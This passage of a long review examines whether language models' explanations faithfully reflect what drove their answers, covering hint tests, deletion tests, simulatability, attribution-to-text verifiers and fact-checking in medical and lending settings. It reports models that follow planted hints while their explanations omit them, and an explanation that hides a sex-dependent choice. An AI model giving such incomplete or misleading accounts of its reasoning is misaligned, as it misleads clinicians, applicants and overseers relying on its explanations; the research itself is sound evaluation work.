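In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to Young, they used six kinds of hint and found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete.

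These rates may still be better than those of non-reasoning models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that non-reasoning models rarely mentioned the cue that had influenced them. Reasoning models did so more often, though the rate varied greatly with the type of cue.

### Changing a factor the explanation cites

Another test starts from the explanation. If it cites the patient's fever, the researcher deletes the fever from the notes and runs the model again. If the diagnosis stays the same, the fever may not have mattered much. The researcher can also change something the explanation omits, such as a swollen calf. If that changes the diagnosis, the explanation left out something that mattered.

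*Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) used 30 medical licensing questions to compare how much changing each concept in a question affected a model's answer with how much influence the model's explanations attributed to that concept. GPT-3.5's explanations had a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50, with a wide 90% interval from 0.18 to 0.77. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. All three models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a better model explains itself more faithfully.

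A model's answer may stay the same after a finding is removed because the remaining findings are enough to support it. For example, a model may still diagnose pneumonia when the patient's fever is left out, because the X-ray shows a shadow. The test then shows that the fever wasn't necessary for the diagnosis, but the fever may still have influenced the original answer.

### Three commercial models on medical questions

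Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, used both kinds of test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran three experiments on 100 questions from MedQA, a set modelled on the American medical licensing exam. In a fourth experiment, people rated answers to patients' questions.

The hint experiment gave the clearest result. The researchers added a line stating that a particular option was correct and asked the models to give two to four sentences of reasoning with their answer. When the hint was right, the models scored 99% or 100%. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

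| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with no hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The last row counts mentions of the hint over all 100 runs, including those in which the answer didn't change. Claude's rate is also 51% in the 80 runs in which it chose the hinted option, since 41 of those explanations mentioned the hint. Claude chose this wrong option about as often when its explanation mentioned the hint (41 of 51 runs) as when it didn't (39 of 49).

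The study's design probably made the models look worse than they would in practice. The user's prompt stated the hint bluntly, and, as noted in the paper, models trained to follow instructions might be expected to comply. A program counted mentions of the hint by searching for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed subtler ones. Even so, the fall in accuracy was very large, and a reader of ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations would have had almost no way to trace it to the hint.

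The deletion experiment is harder to interpret. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked again. Only 10% to 12% of the deletions changed the answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the stated reasons often did not drive the answer, but that doesn't follow, because the remaining text may support the same answer. In the paper's sample question, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and a distinctive blood smear. After the researchers deleted "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still reported his hospital stays for bacterial infections, and the other clues remained.

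The paper also wrongly concludes that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, because it compares percentages of very different totals. ChatGPT originally got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Deletions spoiled 5% of the right answers, or about 4.6 on average, and corrected 31% of the wrong ones, or about 2.5, so its accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. Gemini's fell from 89% to 84%. For Claude, the paper's text reports a fall of one percentage point, but its table shows a fall of eight, from 86% to 78%, and the larger figure fits the paper's other rates.

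In the experiment on position, the prompt began with three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B. The models then picked B when it was wrong only 1% or 2% of the time, so position hardly affected their answers. None of the explanations mentioned position, but that omission is therefore not evidence that they were unfaithful.

For the ratings, five doctors and ten laypeople judged the models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted on a public forum. The doctors saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. This supports the worry that lay readers can't tell a good medical answer from a weaker one. The ratings don't measure faithfulness, because a doctor can judge whether an explanation is sound but can't see what produced the answer.

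### Newer models, and reasoning that readers do not see

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, including flagship models released between late 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 general-knowledge and science questions with six types of hint added. In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to the hinted option, and its reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates by model ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the number of parameters a model used.

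These rates are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but comparing them directly is unreliable. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, had a rate of 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that his judge accepted more kinds of mention.

Disclosure varied widely with the hint's stated source. It was 79.4% when that source was unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was a Stanford professor, and 35.5% when it was the model's own earlier answer. The last two are closer to what happens in a clinic, where a doctor might type in a consultant's opinion or return to an earlier conversation.

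The measured disclosure rate also depends on how researchers detect a mention. Young's main judge, another language model called Claude Sonnet 4, found that 53.9% of cases disclosed the professor's opinion. A second method, which looked for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, found 97.3%. Part of the gap may come from what each method counts as disclosure, since reasoning can name the professor without acknowledging that the answer depends on the professor's opinion.

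A rough keyword count found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers that users normally see. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A high disclosure rate in a model's reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation a doctor sees will disclose what influenced the answer.

The same gap appears in medicine. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), researchers inserted misleading statements into 1,153 medical questions. The models' reasoning mentioned these statements far more often than their visible responses did. Models were also more likely to leave out an unsupported claim about which answer was right than a false piece of clinical evidence. This is a problem because a doctor can check a piece of evidence but may not know that the prompt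 contained somebody's guess.

Neither Young nor Afolabi and colleagues tested a closed flagship model released in 2026, so their figures may not hold for the commercial systems that hospitals can now buy.

### Predicting the model's answer to a similar case

Someone who understands how a tool works should be able to predict its answer for a slightly different patient. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test explanations without planting anything. One model answers a question about a patient and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer and the details of a similar patient, and predicts what the first model will answer for the similar patient. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it.

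Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them. The gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues call this the normalised simulatability gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In one study, researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The yes-or-no questions covered topics such as heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, and income. Explanations helped predictors anticipate the answers of every model, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. Averaged over the models, the gain was largest for diabetes (42.8%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

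Any sensible commentary on a case might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit was thus available from another model with access only to the case and the answer. The additional benefit of a model's own explanation is small but consistent, and it is the best evidence here that a self-explanation can contain information about the model that an outside model lacks.

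Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained this choice by citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint tests are becoming less useful because capable models increasingly resist hints, leaving few changed answers to examine. But the blunt hints in Afolabi and colleagues' study still changed 72% to 82% of answers. In Young's study, hints succeeded in an average of 20.2% to 44.6% of runs, depending on the model.

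The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible. The hint tests show that an influence can change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. The prediction test shows that explanations of ordinary cases are, on average, informative about how a model decides. An explanation could correctly convey that a tool gives great weight to age, yet omit the nurse's guess that changed a particular patient's diagnosis. The predictors in the prediction test were themselves language models, so it is unclear whether a doctor or a patient would learn as much from the same explanations.

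### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests wrongly treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's calculation has too many interacting parts for a few sentences to list every influence, so an explanation that leaves out the hint may still describe other things that contributed to the answer.

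The researchers reasoned that if a model omits a hint from its explanation because space is limited, the hint should appear in some of its responses when it answers the same question many times. They tested this mainly on three small models, generating 128 responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries, and the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint came from hidden labels or visual marks, more tries made little difference for the small models.

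A figure of this kind can be high even when most explanations omit the nurse. If each explanation had an independent 30% chance of mentioning the nurse, the chance that at least one of eight would do so is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. But the doctor reads only one explanation, which would omit the nurse 70% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the risk of cherry-picking, but argue that chance alone would not produce such different patterns for different hints.

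Their other experiment is stronger. They took a chain of thought that the model had written with the hint present but without mentioning it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. The hinted answer became more probable. The unmentioned hint had therefore influenced the answer partly through the chain, so the chain was more than a justification added afterwards.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint does not prove the rest of an explanation false. But for someone deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, an incomplete explanation can do as much harm as an unfaithful one, because she doesn't learn from either that a hint, such as a colleague's guess, changed the model's answer.

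### Problems with altering the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues raise further objections that apply to most of these tests. A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some changes are not caused by the hint. Suppose the hospital repeats its 200 cases without the nurse's line, and 10 of them switch to pneumonia anyway. About 10 of the original 50 changes might then be random, and we would not expect their explanations to mention the nurse. The disclosure rate could be as high as 15 out of 40, or 38%. The hospital can address this by running every version of every case several times.

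Random variation also limits the prediction test. Mayne and colleagues calculated that the model Qwen3-32B was inconsistent enough that even a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

Small changes in wording can also alter an answer, and Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a deleted comma. A test that adds a sentence about the nurse therefore changes both the clinical content and the wording of the prompt. To separate these effects, the hospital could add a clinically irrelevant line of similar length, such as "Triage nurse on duty until eight", and see how many diagnoses change. It could also phrase the nurse's suspicion in several ways.

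Finally, an altered case may be unlike any the tool would handle in use. If a tester removes part of a question, the model may refuse to answer or fill the gap from what it learned in training. Models have been able to label a text as positive or negative after researchers removed every word that expressed a feeling. Changing one fact at a time can also create impossible patients, such as a man whose notes still record a pregnancy. Mayne and colleagues avoided this in their main tests by pairing real records that differed in at most two details, and a hospital with enough records could do the same.

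These problems bias the results in different directions. Random changes make disclosure look too low, while explicit hints may make it look too high. Hints may do this because they are easier to put into words than everyday influences, such as the order of the notes or a leading phrase.

### What a designer may claim

A self-explanation could accurately appear under the heading "Arguments for this diagnosis, written by the software", but no result so far justifies a heading such as "Why the software chose this diagnosis".

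A maker that has tested its product can claim something narrower. For the invented hospital tool, it might write, "In 200 chest-pain cases with version 4.2, a nurse's suspicion changed the diagnosis to pneumonia 50 times, and the on-screen explanation mentioned that suspicion in 15 of those cases." The maker has to name the influence, the kind of case and the version, because how often explanations disclose an influence varies with all three. The claim has to be about the text that users see, and the maker should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

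Even if a test shows that the explanation reports one influence, it may still omit others, such as the swollen calf. Disclosing an influence also doesn't make the answer safe, since Claude followed wrong hints just as often when it mentioned them as when it didn't. If something should never affect the diagnosis, the designer would do better to keep it out of the input than to rely on the explanation to reveal it.

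Even a high disclosure rate would be inadequate for explaining loan refusals. If nine explanations in ten named the real reason, the tenth applicant would still receive a false one and have no way of knowing. The lender has to take the reasons it gives an applicant from the calculation that led to the refusal.

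## Tying the text to a calculation or a source

When a lender refuses a loan, it can take its reasons from the calculation behind the decision and have a language model put them into words. A person or program can then compare those sentences with the numbers to check whether they describe the predictive model correctly. For medical advice, software can also link each statement to a guideline or to the patient's record, so that someone can check whether it is right about medicine or the patient.

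### From numbers to a sentence

In a system that turns attributions into text, a predictive model estimates a risk, an attribution method scores how much each input contributed to the estimate, a language model explains the scores in text, and a verifier checks the text. *Explingo* (2024), an early example, paired a "narrator" that wrote the text with a "grader" that scored it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness.

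SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averages an input's effect on the prediction over the possible combinations of the other inputs. This is laborious for most models. But a linear model only multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and if its inputs are also independent of one another, the calculation shrinks to one line:

attribution = weight × (patient's value − average value)

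*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an invented urgent-care clinic, where staff score patients with chest pain to decide who should have a same-day cardiology review. An abnormal ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) adds 1.0. Elevated troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, also adds 1.0, and age over 65 adds 0.5. A clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1.0. Patients who score 2 or more get the same-day review.

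One patient is over 65, has an abnormal ECG, and has no clear non-cardiac cause. The laboratory has not yet reported the troponin result, so the nurse enters it as 0, and the score is 1.5. The averages in this table are invented. An average of 0.3 means that 30% of the clinic's patients have an abnormal ECG.

| Input | Weight | Patient's value | Average value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
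| Abnormal ECG | 1.0 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Elevated troponin | 1.0 | 0 (pending) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Age over 65 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Clear non-cardiac cause | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The average patient scores 0.2. The four attributions add up to 1.3, which is exactly the difference between that score and this patient's 1.5.

Even these simple numbers are hard to put into words. The last row is positive because half of the clinic's patients have a clear non-cardiac cause and this patient does not. A language model could easily turn that into "the pain comes from the heart", which nobody has established. A correct but clumsier sentence would be "Staff have found no clear cause outside the heart, which raised the score compared with the clinic's average patient."

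The formula also depends on the comparison group, as the lender's choice of principal reasons did. It assumes that age and ECG results are independent, which is doubtful because older people have abnormal ECGs more often. A method that accounts for this correlation could divide the same 1.3 differently between age and the ECG.

### The pending blood test

Suppose the language model writes, "Troponin is not elevated, which lowered the score." This matches the zero in the field and the negative attribution. But the laboratory has not reported a result yet, so the sentence presents a missing result as a normal one. A doctor who believes it may stop waiting for the test that matters most.

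A verifier that compares the sentence only with the numbers will let it through. To catch the error, the verifier needs to know the status of the test, so the software has to store "pending" separately from 0. A simple rule then works: the text may call a test normal or elevated only if the record contains a result. After rejecting the sentence, the system could write:

"The score is 1.5, and the fast track starts at 2. The troponin result is pending and counts as zero. An elevated result would raise the score to 2.5 and put the patient on the fast track."

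The last sentence comes from running the score again with a 1 in the troponin field. In the example by Pafla and colleagues, the troponin result comes back elevated, and the doctor asks why the patient is now on the fast track. The nurse answers, "ECG abnormal plus troponin elevated." She can safely leave out the patient's age because those two findings reach the threshold of 2 by themselves. If the rule had required more than 2, age would have decided the case, and she would have needed to mention it.

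Some software replaces a missing value with the average instead of zero. The attribution for troponin would then be zero, and a text that mentions only the strongest factors would leave out the pending test.

VERDICT, which matches patients to clinical trials, is designed to make such gaps visible by basing each claim in its explanations on the patient's chart or on an openly stated assumption about a missing value. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports that clinicians in blinded comparisons preferred VERDICT's explanations to those of two other systems, and that VERDICT scored 4.94 out of 5 for decision support, against 3.81 for a comparison system. Each comparison covered only 16 patient-trial pairs, and the scores are opinions about the explanations, so they do not show that the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

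Pafla and colleagues use the clinic to argue that a system is explainable when its users have something stable to change and check. After the clinic adds a chatbot, the doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and it answers that this depends on the overall picture. With the score, staff know that the troponin field is worth exactly 1.0. But the chatbot had treated the pending result as uncertain, which the score could not do. A system can offer both advantages by recording the uncertainty and recalculating the score for each possible result. This also works with a far more complicated predictive model, as long as software does the recalculating and the language model only reports the results.

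### Checks that a program can run

Designers often try to prevent errors through the prompt. The prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, calls for exactly one sentence with no facts beyond the evidence. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined whether such instructions are enough. They built a system that predicts loan defaults, then gave a small language model, phi-2, an applicant's details and the four factors that most influenced the prediction. They instructed it to translate these findings without drawing its own inferences.

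In the audited case, a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system estimated a 94% risk of default. The model's text attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, venture plans and rented home, but according to the calculation, the first three had lowered it. The text omitted the size of the loan, which had nearly three times the effect of the next-largest factor.

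Pratama and Tseng think that the model's general knowledge of credit overrode the numbers. Young borrowers and new ventures are often risky, so the invented reasons sound right, and a loan officer would probably not question them. A single case cannot show how often this happens, as the two researchers acknowledge, and phi-2 is tiny by today's standards. They propose three automatic checks:

- **Membership:** every factor in the text was among those supplied to the language model.
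- **Direction:** if the text has a factor raising the risk, its attribution is positive, and if the text has it lowering the risk, its attribution is negative.
- **Coverage:** the text names the factor with the largest attribution.

The loan text fails all three checks. A program can run them almost instantly if the language model first fills in a form with one factor and one direction per line, so that the program doesn't have to interpret prose. When a text fails, Pratama and Tseng recommend replacing it with a fixed template. Because the law requires lenders to give the real reasons for refusing a loan, there seems to be little reason not to use the template from the start.

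These checks are only a minimum. The sentence about troponin would pass them if the text also mentioned the ECG, because troponin was an input and its attribution was negative.

### How many errors a second model catches

Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, use a language model as the verifier. One model, the explainer, turns the output of an attribution method into prose. A different model checks the prose against that output for unfaithful statements, contradictions, omissions and inventions, then accepts or rejects it. If the prose is rejected, the verifier gives a reason and the explainer tries again.

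The researchers tested the system on predictions about incomes, photographs, film reviews, diamond prices and wine. They labelled the explainers' texts by hand as right or wrong and compared the verifiers' decisions with these labels. The last column of this table is calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Explainer | Verifier | Wrong texts written | Wrong texts accepted | Correct texts rejected | Share of accepted texts that were wrong |
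|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3 30B | 209 of 940 | 27 | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 209 of 940 | 200 | 23 | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | GPT-OSS 20B | 234 of 720 | 53 | 19 | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Qwen3 30B | 234 of 720 | 51 | 80 | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS 20B | 188 of 459 | 18 | 30 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 188 of 459 | 184 | 3 | 40.7% |

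With the best pair, the share of wrong texts fell from 22.2% to 3.6%, so about one accepted explanation in 27 was still wrong. The paper's prose reports that the verifier blocked 164 of the 209 wrong texts, but its table gives 182. The lower number seems to come from subtracting all 45 of the verifier's mistakes from 209, although 18 of those mistakes were rejections of correct texts.

The paper also reports that verification raised accuracy from 77.8% to 95.21%, but the first figure is the share of the explainer's texts that were correct, while the second is the share of the verifier's judgements that were correct. The second measure can be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 judged 76.3% of GPT-OSS's texts correctly but accepted 200 of the 209 wrong ones, so it would have done little to protect readers from errors. A maker should therefore report how many wrong texts its verifier accepts.

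The researchers also put 65 wrong explanations through the rewriting loop, with up to ten rewrites each. The verifier eventually accepted a text for 63 of them with three of the four pairs of models they tried, and for 64 with the fourth. But the verifier can be wrong, and each rewrite gives it another chance to accept an error. The best verifier accepted 13% of wrong texts. If every rewrite were still wrong and the verifier's mistakes were independent, the chance of it accepting at least one of five versions would be 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. The real risk is lower because rewriting often fixes the error, but people would have to check the final texts to find out how much lower. It seems safer to allow one or two attempts and then fall back on a template.

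The loop is also slow. Mermigkis and colleagues estimate that each explanation takes about three minutes, at 30 seconds per model call. That may be acceptable for a loan decision, but the limit for the emergency doctor was one minute.

The experiment included no medical data and no readers. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people attribution charts with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 and of their trust by 0.26. These ratings rose most among participants with the least experience of such charts. But the study did not measure whether anyone understood the predictions better. In a survey in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that heart-rhythm reports based on SHAP and a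 language model increase trust, but the survey did not measure whether they understood the predictions better either.

### When the numbers themselves mislead

A text can match the attributions and still leave out what its reader needs. In Pratama and Tseng's system, an applicant's previous default ranked 16th of 17 inputs because another input, the loan grade, already reflected it. A letter that gave the grade as the reason would match the attributions. But the applicant would not learn that a past default had lowered her grade, so she would have no reason to check that the default was recorded correctly. A lender has to trace a combined input like the loan grade back to the facts behind it.

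Information is also lost before the language model starts to write. The system passed on only four factors, which accounted for 72.3% of the total attribution on average. Pratama and Tseng had chosen those four by averaging SHAP and LIME scores. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three, and the averaged ranking matched neither method's.

Another safeguard is to show an explanation only when two systems make the same prediction. Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tried this with a public diabetes dataset. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, made one prediction. A language model with access to medical texts made the other and explained it.

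The random forest was right for 75% of patients and the language model for 71%, and they agreed on 82%. There were only two possible answers, so exactly one model was right whenever they disagreed. That means both were right for about 64% of patients and both were wrong for about 18%. So roughly 22% of the explanations shown (18 of every 82) would have supported a wrong prediction. The random forest alone was wrong for 25%, so requiring agreement barely reduced the error rate.

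The language model also generated the explanation, so even when both systems give the same answer, the text does not show how the random forest reached it.

### Linking each claim to a source

To judge whether advice is medically sound, a reader needs guidelines and records, regardless of the attributions. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The language model writes its answer from these passages, and the reader sees links to them.

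This works only if the search finds the right documents. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), by researchers at Google and the publisher BMJ, tests models on 4,561 scenarios based on 436 entries in *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference work. Searching improved the models' adherence to the guidance, and AI assistance helped primary care doctors write more complete plans. But the models still had trouble adapting to updated or international guidance, and retrieving guidelines for patients whose illness was not yet clear. The man with a clot in his lung was that kind of patient. A search for guidance on pneumonia would return sound advice about pneumonia and probably nothing about clots.

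A link at the end of a paragraph also leaves the reader guessing which of its statements the source supports. Atomic fact-checking deals with this by splitting an answer into single claims and checking each one separately. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, combined it with retrieval for medical questions. Applied to the invented pneumonia case, with advice to start antibiotics added, the method might give this:

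| Claim | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He has a mild fever | Today's measurements | Supported |
| The X-ray shows a shadow at the base of the right lung | Radiologist's report | Supported |
| These findings show that he has pneumonia | Pneumonia guideline | Not supported: they fit pneumonia but do not exclude other causes |
| He should start antibiotics today | Pneumonia guideline | Supported only if he has pneumonia |

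The third row is useful because the original paragraph only implied this claim, by listing findings and letting the doctor draw the conclusion. When the claim is written out separately, the doctor can see that nothing supports it.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce new errors. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors checked 46 claims that a model had extracted from 20 sentences, and rated 96.4% of them faithful to the original. In one unfaithful claim, the model had dropped the qualification that melatonin reduced the toxicity of chemotherapy in "some studies". If each claim had an independent 96.4% chance of being faithful, all the claims in an answer split into ten would be faithful only 69% of the time. The screen should therefore show the original sentence beside the claims.

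A designer can also require the language model to quote the exact words it relies on, as in *Show Your Work*, a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials. A program can then search the source for each quotation and reject any that do not appear there. But the program cannot tell whether a quotation supports the claim, or whether the next sentence of a clinical guideline makes an exception, for example for patients with kidney disease.

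Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgement, and experts often disagree. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, three human experts and five language models checked facts against summaries of research on prostate cancer. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.43 among the experts but 0.67 between the panel of experts and the panel of models. Combining several judgements therefore seems to give a more consistent verdict than relying on one person.

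The same study rated 88.9% of the content in model-written scientific summaries as faithful, compared with 61.6% in human-written plain-language summaries. The human texts came from a different collection and served a different purpose, so this difference does not show that the models were more careful than people.

In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues question whether fully automatic fact-checking suits medicine. Their doubts apply most to broad or vague claims. A program can reasonably check whether a record contains a troponin result, but it is much less suited to checking the claim "this treatment is safe", which depends on the patient, the dose and what the reader means by safe.

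### A citation can make wrong advice more convincing

Research on citation errors goes out of date quickly. For example, a test in the journal BMJ Open covers chatbots as they were in February 2025, and those products have changed since. Invented references are the easiest citation errors to expose, because a search for the title finds nothing, but somebody has to read a real article to discover that it does not support the claim.

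In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source supported the model's answer.

| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted correct advice | Resisted incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the answer | 34% | 92% |
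| At least one supported the answer | 77% | 35% |

Physicians who judged that a source supported the model's answer were much more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, so the table cannot prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. Physicians already convinced by an answer may have read its sources more generously. Either way, physicians' judgements that a source supported an answer did little to protect them from wrong answers.

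In *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration*, Li, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared a general assistant with a system of several AI agents built to help clinicians prepare cases for tumour boards, the meetings where specialists plan a patient's cancer treatment. They similarly found that links to sources and a record of the agents' steps did not make clinicians' trust match what the systems could do.

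### What the oncology trial measured

*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology Decision Support* reports a trial with 356 clinicians in which trust rose from 27% to 67% with atomic fact-checking. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.94, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating with fact-checking would be higher than about 83% of the ratings in the comparison group.

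These figures all measure trust rather than correct decisions, so they cannot show whether clinicians would have doubted a bad recommendation in the same format. The results for the 46 physicians are a reason to worry that clinicians would not have.

A trial to test this would need some wrong recommendations that contain a false claim, which the checking should expose, and others that contain only true claims.

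### True claims, bad advice

*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) tests automated fact-checking on a scenario in which a 23-year-old woman asks whether retinoid treatment for acne is safe. A chatbot could answer that retinoids are effective, often cause dry skin and are well tolerated by most patients, and each claim could pass a check against a reliable source. But retinoid tablets can cause severe birth defects, and the chatbot would not have asked whether she is or might become pregnant. The paper also illustrates how a language model could help a patient rewrite her question to include the information that safety depends on.

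Checking each claim in an explanation cannot reveal a missing one, so the designer needs a second check that starts from the source. A treatment guideline lists criteria for who should and should not receive the treatment, and software can mark each criterion as met, not met or unknown. The answer given to the woman would then include the line "Pregnancy: unknown", and the software could withhold the recommendation until she said whether she was pregnant. The list should also include the guideline's date and country.

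An explanation also needs a source for the step from its claims to its recommendation. "The guideline recommends this drug" and "the patient has this disease" may both be true even though the guideline reserves the drug for patients who have already tried another, and this patient has not. Software can catch this error if it has to cite the passage that links this patient to this treatment, including any conditions.

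A diagnosis has no such list of conditions, so the check has to start from the patient's record. Software can show the doctor which findings in the record are missing from the explanation. Most of them will be irrelevant, and a long list would be as useless as none, so clinicians would have to decide beforehand which findings matter for each complaint. For chest pain, these should include signs of a clot in the leg. The software would then have added a line to the man's explanation: "Recorded but not mentioned above: swollen calf."

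## Choosing the form of explanation for clinicians

A line such as "Recorded but not mentioned above: swollen calf" could stand under a bare diagnosis, inside a long argument or beside a marked X-ray. The form affects how often clinicians follow the advice, including when it is wrong. The invented pneumonia tool might present the man with the blood clot in any of these ways:

| Form | What the doctor would see |
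|---|---|
| Answer only | "Pneumonia" |
| Short rationale | "Pneumonia, because of the fever, the raised white cell count and the shadow on the X-ray" |
| Ranked differential diagnosis | Pneumonia first, a blood clot in the lung second, then three more conditions, with a sentence on each |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Several paragraphs that go through the symptoms, blood tests and X-ray and arrive at pneumonia |
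| Heat map | The X-ray with a coloured patch over the shadow |
| Text with image | The coloured patch and a sentence about the shadow |
| Attribution chart | Bars showing how much each finding raised or lowered the estimate |

A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors learn to write one so that they don't settle on an answer too early. It looks like the safest choice here because it at least includes the clot.

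### Radiologists with three kinds of text

In an experiment published in 2026, step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists the most, while the list helped them little. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, typing the diagnosis instead of picking it from options. The cases came from the Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles in the New England Journal of Medicine.

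The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. A control group of 24 had no AI support. The other three groups saw text GPT-4 had written in response to different prompts, with its errors left in.

| What the radiologists saw | Radiologists | Average length | Model's diagnosis was right | Gain in accuracy over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
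| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 30 | 209 words | 65% (first choice), 80% (anywhere in the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the step-by-step group clearly beat the radiologists without AI. It also scored 7.2 points higher than the group with the standard output (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than the group with the list (3.2 to 16.3).

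The standard output could include a short explanation, although the paper's abstract describes it as a diagnosis without one. The methods section allows for "a concise rationale", and the published example cites the scans and the patient's history before it names the cancer. The 7.2 points therefore mostly reflect the difference between a short explanation and a long one, since no group saw only diagnoses without explanations.

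#### The model was not equally accurate in each form

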